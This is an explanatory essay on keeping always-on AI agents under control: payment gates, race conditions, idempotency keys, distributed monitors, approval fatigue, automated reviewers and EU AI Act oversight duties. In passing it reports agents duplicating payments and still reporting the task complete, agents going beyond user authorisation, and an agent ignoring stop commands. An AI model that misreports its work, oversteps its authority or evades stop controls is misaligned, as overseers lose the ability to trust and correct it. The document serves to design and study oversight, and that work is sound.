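If events never reached the monitor, AgenticRV marks the monitor as out of sync with the system instead of letting it continue with incomplete data. The company decides in advance whether actions may go ahead without a usable verdict. Payments should wait, but supplier lookups could continue. Ferrando leaves the recovery procedure to the engineers who deploy the system.

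### Changing a rule while the agent is running

If an assistant works for years, some of its rules will change. Suppose that at noon on Wednesday the company extends the life of an approval from 24 to 48 hours. An approval from 17:20 on Monday should now be valid until 17:20 on Wednesday, but the monitor deleted it on Tuesday evening under the old rule. The monitor will wrongly block the approved payment unless someone reloads the older approvals from the log.

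Making a rule stricter causes a different problem. If at 10:45 the company shortens the deadline for receipts to 30 minutes, the receipt for a payment made at 10:00 is immediately 15 minutes overdue, even though the new rule didn't exist at 10:30. The fair solution is to let each duty keep the deadline that applied when it arose. But if the company discovers a fraud and cuts the life of approvals to 12 hours, it probably wants the new limit to cover approvals already given. The formula doesn't determine whether a change should apply retroactively, so a person has to decide each time.

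A new rule may also depend on events from before it existed. When the manager writes "don't pay the printer until the posters arrive", the posters may have been in the stockroom since last week. A monitor that records deliveries only from that moment would hold the payment indefinitely, waiting for a delivery that has already happened. Whoever adds the rule has to supply its starting state (here, whether the posters have arrived) as well as its formula.

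The log should record which version of each rule produced each verdict. Otherwise, an auditor who replays March's payments under June's rules could find violations that the assistant never committed and miss some that it did.

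## What breaks when events overlap or arrive late?

Suppose 4,000 euros have left the company's account today, and the manager approves two 800-euro invoices in separate emails sent a second apart. Each email starts its own run. A gate holds every payment and checks it against rule C's daily limit of 5,000 euros.

| Time | First run | Second run | Left the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:05 | The gate reads the total, 4,000 | | 4,000 |
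| 14:00:06 | | The gate reads the total, 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 14:00:07 | 4,800 is within the limit, so the payment goes out | | 4,800 |
| 14:00:08 | | 4,800 is within the limit, so the payment goes out | 5,600 |

Both checks used the right rule and a total that was correct when the gate read it, but the second check was out of date by the time its payment went out.

### When a gate can guarantee a safety rule

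A gate keeps an agent's completed actions within a safety rule if Ferrando's four assumptions hold. The table below lists them again, with the ways they can fail. The proof takes the actions in order. An agent that has done nothing has broken no rule. If the history so far obeys the rule, it will still obey it after the next request, because the gate either blocks the action, which leaves the history unchanged, or releases it only if the history with that action added obeys the rule. The same reasoning covers every later action, so the guarantee holds even if the agent never finishes.

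The two payments at 14:00 break the assumption that checks and effects happen one at a time. A well-ordered log wouldn't have helped, since it can order two payments after both have gone out. Ferrando's experiments avoid the problem by sending one request at a time. Event-driven operation can break the other assumptions too.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect passes a decision point | A program left running by an earlier run pays directly, or the network delivers one request twice | Give only the gate the bank password, and label each payment so that the bank can recognise a duplicate |
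| One check and effect at a time | Two events start two runs | A single worker, a lock or a reserved budget |
| Every violating request rejected | News of a debit or a blocked supplier arrives late | Fetch the facts at the moment of payment, and leave room for what may be missing |
| A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, blocks the action | The monitor answers too late and the harness goes ahead without it | Refuse any payment that has no verdict by the deadline |

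### One worker, a lock or a reservation

The event inbox that Anthropic recommends prevents competing runs if it has a single worker. But a run can take minutes, and everything else in the inbox has to wait. If the manager writes "stop paying Birch" while the assistant is working through Birch's invoice, the assistant may not read the message until the money has been sent. Such instructions should therefore go straight to the gate.

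A lock lets several runs proceed but makes them take turns at some step. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of lock on four agents that made conflicting changes to the same customer orders, such as cancelling an order while another agent changed its address. Locking each tool call separately left 4.9 conflicts per run, almost as many as with no lock, because an agent could read an order, release the lock, and then act on what it had read. Locking the whole job prevented every conflict but made agents wait even when their orders were unrelated.

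For rule C, a short lock is enough if the gate holds it while reading the total, deciding and paying. Reserving the money is even faster. The gate sets aside 800 euros of the day's remaining 1,000 in a single database step, then contacts the bank. Only 200 euros are then left for the second run, so the gate refuses its payment. If the bank rejects the first payment, the gate returns the 800 euros to the budget.

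Many conflicts involve no number that a gate could reserve. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one from a live server cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software, while another had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair, so the copy ran the faulty version. Both agents did what they had been told and reported success. If either had finished before the other began, the copy would have been sound.

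Database researchers call a concurrent execution serializable if its result matches that of running the same jobs one at a time in some order. On ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues chose to create conflicts, uncoordinated agents produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. In a simpler test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same stored item and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

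Standard database methods for handling conflicts work poorly for agents because an agent may think for minutes between reading and writing. In the *CoAgent* tests, agents that held locks throughout a job often waited for each other and finished barely faster than agents working in turn. Letting them run freely and redoing any job that conflicted was slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens. *CoAgent* instead tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair only the affected steps. This came within 5% of the correctness of working in turn and was 1.4 times as fast.

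That method relies on the model to judge whether a change matters, and a low-cost model got this wrong in 5% of trials. *CoAgent* fixes an order among the agents at the start. To avoid this risk with payments and outgoing mail, it holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. An always-on agent never finishes, so the company would have to treat each invoice as a separate job.

### Facts that change after the check

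Locks control the assistant's own runs, but not the manager, the bank or the suppliers. Any of them can change a fact after a run checks it and before the run acts on it, even when only one run is active.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated office tasks that needed at least two tool calls. They judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between a check and the action that relied on it. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans barely helped, and an automatic detector found at most a quarter of the risky sequences. Merging the check and the action into one tool worked better, cutting the gap from about 1.7 seconds to less than a tenth of a second, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. With all three defences, the share of runs that contained such a gap fell from 12% to 8%.

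Web pages can change while an agent is deciding what to do. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on buying a ticket only if it cost at most 600 dollars. The page showed 500 dollars while the agent was planning and 700 by the time it clicked. All ten agents failed. Three of them coped with pop-ups and moving buttons because they selected page elements by name instead of by position on the screen, but selecting by name doesn't help when only the price changes.

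Jiang and colleagues then tried two defences on one of the agents. Warning the agent in its prompt made no measurable difference. Software that watched the page and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed prevented the failure in all 14 test cases. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which a change could go unnoticed, compared with a planning time of around ten seconds. However, it also cancels actions after harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement.

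Only the system that carries out the action can close the remaining gap. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent send each action with a precondition, which the browser checks in the same step as the action. A bank could similarly accept instructions such as "pay 800 euros if today's total is still 4,000". It would then have refused the second payment at 14:00 even without a lock. The evidence on agents is still thin. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only these two papers on the problem.

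### A payment that may or may not have happened

Suppose the assistant asks the bank to pay Acme and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, the bank may have paid Acme but its reply was lost, or the bank may still be processing the payment. If the assistant tries again, it may pay Acme twice, but if it doesn't, Acme may never get the money.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 simulated episodes of this kind with nine models. When only the reply was lost, the leading models nearly always checked the records before trying again, and they duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, the model tried again, and both requests went through in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of episodes. In nine out of ten episodes with a duplicate, the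 agent reported that the task was complete.

Li proves that careful checking can't solve this. Suppose the assistant has requested a payment to Acme and the bank hasn't responded. If the request was lost, the assistant has to send it again to finish the job. Say it does so within an hour. If the original request is instead still being processed and takes two hours, every check during the first hour gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. The assistant therefore sends the payment again, and Acme gets paid twice.

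If the bank guarantees a maximum delay, the assistant can solve the problem by waiting that long, plus the time the records take to update, and then checking them. Few services state such a limit. A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the assistant attaches to a payment and reuses if it tries again. The bank carries out only one payment per label, so repeating the request does no harm. When Li made keys available for every action in the simulation, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second.

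The harness can attach the keys more reliably than the model can. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. In Li's tests, when software attached the keys automatically, each action happened exactly once in 99% of episodes.

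A harness crash can cause the same uncertainty. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which a new harness reads the session log and resumes from the last event. If the old harness crashed after paying Acme but before logging the payment, the new one may pay again. The harness should therefore log the intended payment and its key before contacting the bank. *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that a well-known correctness proof for software that resumes in this way excludes calls to outside services because repeating them can have visible effects.

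### Judging rules with events missing

While Acme's payment is unresolved, the gate still has to decide about other invoices. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a list of every situation consistent with the evidence so far and allows only actions that would break no rule in any of them. The method can use probabilities to choose among the allowed actions, but not to permit a forbidden one.

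Suppose the bank has confirmed 4,000 euros of payments today but hasn't confirmed whether the 800-euro payment to Acme went through. The true total is either 4,000 or 4,800 euros. A new payment of 500 euros would bring it to 4,500 or 5,300, so the gate refuses the payment because the total could exceed the 5,000-euro limit. It could allow a payment of up to 200 euros. This extends the shield's method to a case where the gate doesn't know the current state.

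A shield that receives its information late can use the same reasoning. If the bank reports automatic debits an hour after they happen, the gate has to leave room for any debits that may have occurred in the last hour and any still to come. The guarantee still holds, but a longer delay requires a larger margin and causes more refusals. If there is no limit on how late the reports may be or how much money they may involve, the gate can't safely allow any payment.

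Zhu and colleagues tested two language models on simulated tasks with unclear outcomes, with 58 attempts in all for each method. When a planning program advised the models, a checker could certify 30 attempts as complete and safe, compared with 9 when the models had the same evidence but no advice. In a separate test without language models, simpler strategies did as well as the planner, so elaborate planning may not be needed. The planner and the simpler strategies all received a complete list of what could go wrong, which a real company would have to compile for itself.

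The harm from a missing event depends on what it would have told the monitor.

| Late or lost event | The monitor's mistake | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| An approval | Blocks a valid payment | Ask the manager again |
| News that a supplier is blocked | Allows a forbidden payment | Look up the supplier's status when paying |
| The bank's confirmation of a payment | Counts too little money if it waits for the confirmation | Count each payment when the gate releases it |
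| An automatic debit | Counts too little money | Leave room for unreported debits |
| The record of a sent receipt | Reports a violation that didn't happen | Wait for late records before the final verdict |

The last row matters because a verdict of "false" is permanent only if the trace up to that point is complete. The printer's payment went out at 17:21, so a monitor for rule B would report a violation at 18:21 if it had no record of a receipt. If the mail server's record of the 17:52 receipt then arrived at 18:30, that verdict would turn out to be wrong. *Atomix* waits for similar completeness before it makes an action final. It holds the action until the program coordinating the agents confirms that no earlier work on the same records can still arrive.

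Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the manager unblocks Birch at 11:00 and blocks it again at 11:05, but the second message arrives first. A monitor that keeps whatever arrived last will allow payments to Birch. If the sending system numbers its messages, the monitor can ignore the older one and detect a lost message from a gap in the numbers. Losing the most recent message leaves no gap, so the sender also has to report its latest number at regular intervals.

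### Several agents without a common clock

Everything so far assumes one gate that receives all the events. Ferrando also assumes this and leaves distributed traces out of scope. Agents that work on different machines and send each other messages may have no shared order of events.

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, gives the example of a team of coding agents. A tester reports that a code change has passed its tests, then finds a fault and sends a second message. Another agent, the committer, decides whether to merge the change while that second message is still on its way. A log sorted by sending time lists the fault report before the merge, even though the committer had no way of knowing about the fault.

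Causal Past Logic evaluates rules using only what an agent could know. An event is in the committer's causal past if the committer took part in it, or if news of it could have reached the committer through a chain of messages. The central part of the merge rule, slightly simplified, is:

@Tester( status ≠ failed S status = passed )

The symbol S means "since", and @Tester moves to the tester's latest event in the committer's causal past. The formula is true if, as of that event, the tests had passed and not failed since. The full rule also requires the test result to be for the code version that the committer is about to merge, much as rule A requires the approval and the payment to match.

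To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a vector clock, a set of counters showing how many of each other agent's events it has learned about. Every message carries the sender's counters, along with the facts and partial results that the rules need. The recipient copies an entry only if the sender's counter is higher than its own, so a message that arrives late can't replace newer information. Bollig used the proof checker Lean to prove that each agent's monitor gives the verdict that the logic defines. In the coding example, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

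The committer still merges faulty code. Its monitor has correctly judged that what the committer knew justified the merge, which helps an investigator decide which agent was at fault. For an irreversible action, the company may want a stronger safeguard. The committer could in effect take a lock by asking the tester for its current result and requiring it to start no new tests until the merge is done.

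Rule C has a harder problem if two agents can make payments. When they pay at the same moment, neither payment is in the other's causal past, so no rule of this kind can add them up in time. The company could route all payments through one gate, or give each agent its own limit of 2,500 euros. Separate limits require no messages, but an agent would refuse an invoice for 3,000 euros even on a day when the other had spent nothing.

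### Stopping halfway

Suppose a crash, or a stop command from the manager, ends a run after the assistant has paid Acme but before it has updated the ledger and sent the receipt. Another run could finish the remaining steps or try to undo the payment. Database researchers call a long job a saga if each step has a compensating action, such as requesting a refund for a mistaken payment.

Compensation doesn't erase what happened. If Acme refunds 800 euros after the day's payments have reached 5,600, the company gets the money back but has still broken rule C. The compensating action can fail or time out like any other, and Zhu and colleagues note that a service may offer no way to cancel a request it has accepted. They also forbid undoing a step while a later one still depends on it.

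*Atomix* therefore carries out reversible actions, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation, straight away, but holds actions it can't reverse, such as emails and money transfers, until the rest of the job has succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 500 jobs that failed or became invalid before they were complete. A system that relied on compensation alone sent 400 emails that should not have gone out, while *Atomix* sent none. *Atomix* also delivered all 500 emails from jobs that succeeded. The protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails, *Atomix* sent 300 that should not have gone out.

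The accounts assistant can't undo a payment or an emailed receipt, and it has to make the payment first because the receipt depends on the bank's confirmation. If the payment goes through and the mail server then fails, no software between the assistant and the two services can guarantee that both actions happen or neither does. *Atomix* retries a limited number of times, then records which action took effect and which failed so that a person can deal with the rest.

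The system also needs a way to choose the compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for leaving this choice to a language model, which may invent an action that doesn't work. In *CoAgent*, each reversible tool comes with its own undo program and saves whatever that program will need before acting. For instance, a tool that deletes a database first makes a copy.

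Researchers disagree about whether undoing an action needs fresh permission. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that permits an action also permits its reversal if the conditions for the action no longer hold. *Agent libOS* would require separate authorisation. Suppose the assistant discovers at three in the morning that it has paid the wrong supplier. It could try to recall the money at once under the first approach, but might have to wait for the manager under the second. By then the approval behind the payment may have expired. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that tests how well an agent can undo a tool's effects after its authority has lapsed.

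## How can people supervise an agent that works while they are away?

A manager who is asleep can't approve an agent's actions, but can decide beforehand what it may do alone and read afterward what it did. The makers of always-on agents offer controls for both, and others for managers who are away but have a phone.

### Controls that act before the effect

The strictest control removes the agent's ability to act. When one of OpenAI's dots looks for ways to help without a request, it uses read-only tools. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats a case from OpenAI's launch post that is similar to the accounts assistant's work. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Read-only work still carries some risk, since the OpenClaw agents that passed on false claims had picked them up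 just by reading posts.

Dots can also act, within limits that the user sets. Custom Rules can block an action or make it wait for approval, according to Keverenge, and the user must always do some jobs, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. An employee's settings for connected apps can't override the company workspace's policies, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

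With OpenAI's Remote feature, a user can approve an action from a phone while the agent works on a computer elsewhere. Requests that nobody answers are harder to handle. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the documentation for an agent called Grok Bot, a request from a chat the user is in waits for an answer, but one from work that started without the user, such as a scheduled routine, expires after about ten minutes and the action doesn't run.

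This differs from the 24-hour limit in rule A, which applies after the manager has said yes. Under a ten-minute limit, the printer's payment would not have gone out on the Monday, because the assistant asked soon after 16:00 and the manager replied at 17:20. That failure is safe but inconvenient. An expired request may also come with a button that always allows the action in future, and the risk is that a manager tired of expired requests might press it.

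Spending and rate limits work without anyone having to respond. Rule C is a spending limit, and a gate can apply it before each payment. A rate limit, such as ten emails an hour, would restrict how much an agent stuck in a loop could do. Neither kind of limit depends on whether an action is good or bad, so rule C allows a payment of 1,800 euros to a fraudster just as it allows one to the printer.

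The company can also change what the agent's credentials permit. In Anthropic's hosting service, a running session starts using a changed key at its next call. If the bank issues keys with different permissions, the company could replace a key that allows payments with a read-only one, without restarting the agent.

### Controls during and after the work

*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes an activity view where users can see a dot's background work and stop or redirect it. Stopping the work prevents the remaining steps but doesn't undo the completed ones. Administrators of OpenAI's workspace agents can see every run and suspend an agent, and Anthropic's customers can pause a scheduled agent and resume it later.

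Pausing an agent doesn't necessarily remove its access. All of a user's Grok Bots share one cloud computer, and deleting a bot leaves its files and browser sessions there. If one bot had logged in to the company's bank, another could still use that login. xAI therefore advises users to pause routines, sign out of websites and revoke connections.

Claude's routines post their results in a workplace chat channel, where people can read them later. Under one of Anthropic's sample instructions, Claude checks several channels once a day and posts only when there is something to report. If no message appears, people can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the routine didn't run. With a daily message confirming the check, they could tell the difference, but they might start ignoring it.

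| Control | Example | Before or after the effect? | Needs a person at that moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only background work | Dots | Before | No |
| Rule that blocks an action | Dots | Before | No |
| Approval request | Dots, Grok Bot | Before | Yes |
| Request that expires | Grok Bot | Before | No |
| Spending or rate limit | Rule C | Before, if a gate applies it | No |
| Live view with a stop control | Dots | After the completed steps, before the rest | Yes |
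| Pause | Anthropic's scheduled agents | Before later runs | Yes |
| Digest | Claude's routines | After | No |

An approval request is the only control that lets a person judge a particular action before it takes effect, so its value depends on how well people judge.

### What people do with approval requests

Most of the data comes from Claude Code, where programmers approve or reject the agent's requests to run commands. Users accept 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

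Anthropic reports an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated reviewer built on a language model, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

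Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so sending fewer requests would not alone have made them reliable.

Auto mode blocked 937 commands, including 800 that people approved. Requiring human approval as well would have blocked only six more, and someone would still have had to answer every request.

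The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a bookkeeper handling the company's money. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the result, because it announces in the article that auto mode will become the default. The experiment is more informative about rapid approval of technical commands than about a manager who gets four payment requests a day, each with a familiar name and an amount.

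People do seem to engage with some requests, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger, but either way they have read it. A manager would probably look more closely at a payment request that showed how the invoice differs from the supplier's previous ones than at one that showed a raw tool call.

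People also turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. An Anthropic study from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. This habit doesn't transfer easily to an agent that works while they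 are away, because they have to be watching to interrupt it.

### Letting a model answer the requests

If people approve nearly everything, a company could have software review the agent's requests first, as OpenAI does with Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a second agent reviewed them instead and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

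The snapshot measures how much interruption the reviewer prevented, but not how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* estimates how often an earlier version of its reviewer made that kind of error. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, though it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because they had approved a similar action earlier. For the accounts assistant, that would mean treating approval for Acme as covering Birch. This mistake can't happen with the table of approvals behind rule A, because it compares the supplier and the amount exactly.

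Anthropic accepts that the reviewer may be worse than a person who carefully checks every action, and it recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without an interface for asking, it ends the process. An always-on agent working at night often runs without one, so its owner should decide in advance what happens to unfinished work.

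### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose the company gives the assistant more to do, so that it takes 400 actions a day and consults the manager on 5% of them, or 20 a day. Reading these requests takes the manager 20 minutes a day at one minute each, or an hour at three minutes each. If they arrive evenly around the clock, six or seven come during the manager's eight hours of sleep.

The number of harmful actions that get through depends on two things besides the number of requests. One is whether the assistant asks about the right actions, and the other is whether the manager notices what is wrong:

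missed = H × (1 − c × a)

Here H is the number of harmful actions the assistant attempts, c is the share of them it asks the manager about, and a is the share of those that the manager refuses. The next table shows what happens to 100 harmful actions. The figures are illustrative, as is the assumption that the assistant asks about the riskiest actions first.

| Share of actions asked about | Requests a day | Review time at one minute each | Harmful actions put to the manager | Missed if the manager refuses 90% | Missed if 50% | Missed if 10% |
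|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4 minutes | 50 | 55 | 75 | 95 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 minutes | 80 | 28 | 60 | 92 |
| 25% | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 90 | 19 | 55 | 91 |
| 100% | 400 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 100 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

Asking more reduces the misses in every column, but the manager's accuracy will probably fall as requests rise from 20 to 100 a day. If it falls from 90% to 50%, misses rise from 28 to 55, and the manager spends five times as long on requests. With these figures, asking at 25% instead of 5% helps only if accuracy stays above 80%.

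A reviewer who refuses only 10% of harmful actions, close to the rate for Anthropic's testers, would miss at least 90 out of 100 even if the assistant asked for approval every time. Improving the requests would help such a reviewer far more than adding to their number.

Automated review can greatly reduce the number of requests that reach a person. At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would send its manager about 29 requests a day without the reviewer and roughly one every eight days with it. The manager could read each request carefully at that rate, but would get little practice, and almost everything would depend on what the automated reviewer had let through.

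A company can measure *a* instead of guessing it by occasionally sending the manager false invoices, with the payment tool disconnected, and counting how many the manager approves. The manager would need to know that these tests take place, and might read the real requests more carefully as a result.

### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Article 14). Oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The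 article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

The Act doesn't list paying suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the accounts assistant. They could apply if the company also used it to screen job applicants or assess whether individual customers are creditworthy.

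Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A company should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original date.

Article 14 covers the whole period of use, which for an always-on agent includes the whole night. It doesn't require a person to approve every action or watch without a break. On a lenient reading, it would be enough for the manager to be able to stop the agent from a phone at any time. On a stricter reading, someone would have to be able to notice a problem and react to it, which for a risky job means having a person on call.

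The stricter reading seems closer to the meaning of "effectively". A stop control doesn't help a manager who doesn't know anything is wrong, and a payment takes about a second. The control also has to work, unlike the stop commands Summer Yue sent to OpenClaw from her phone.

A company could have the harness hold irreversible actions, such as payments, until someone is available, so that a manager who was away overnight can still prevent them in the morning. The harness would carry out reversible work overnight and wake the person on call only for problems that can't wait. Stopping the agent must also leave things in a safe state, which is difficult if the stop comes between a payment and its receipt. Whether a regulator would accept this would depend on the system and the harm it could do. If a system has to make urgent decisions about people at night, waiting until morning may itself be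 harmful.

### Approve the action or audit the outcome?

One view is that people should approve each consequential action, and the case for this is strongest when an error can't be undone. Partnership on AI recommends matching the strength of real-time controls to the stakes of an action, how reversible it is, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent with persistent memory that chooses its own tools needs stronger controls than one that follows a fixed workflow. The accounts assistant's payments call for strong controls on all three criteria.

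The opposing view is that people should set limits, let the agent work within them and check the results. The figures on approval habits support this view, as does the fact that an agent can work all night while its manager doesn't. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy takes a similar position, recommending that policymakers focus on enabling people to intervene instead of imposing rigid controls, according to a short summary, *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026). Anthropic sells such agents, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because a rule requiring approval for everything would lead people to approve many actions without thinking about them.

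Audits come too late to prevent errors, and they can also take weeks to find one. Suppose 1% of the assistant's receipts contain an error and the manager checks 20 random receipts each week. The chance of finding at least one error each week is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), so the first discovery takes five and a half weeks on average, and the assistant keeps making the mistake in the meantime. Checking receipts can also become as automatic as approving commands.

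The two views differ less once the number of actions is known. At four payments a day, the manager can review each one carefully, and preventing a single fraudulent payment easily justifies a few minutes' work. At 200 a day, the same policy would produce the habit that Anthropic measured. The company would then do better to require approval for new payees, changed account numbers and unusually large amounts, and to let the rest through under a daily limit. Auditing is reasonable for receipts at either volume, since most mistakes in them can be fixed with an apology and a corrected copy.

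Someone needs time to audit whichever actions the company chooses. A manager who saves an hour a day by approving fewer requests but spends none of it reading the digests has only reduced supervision.
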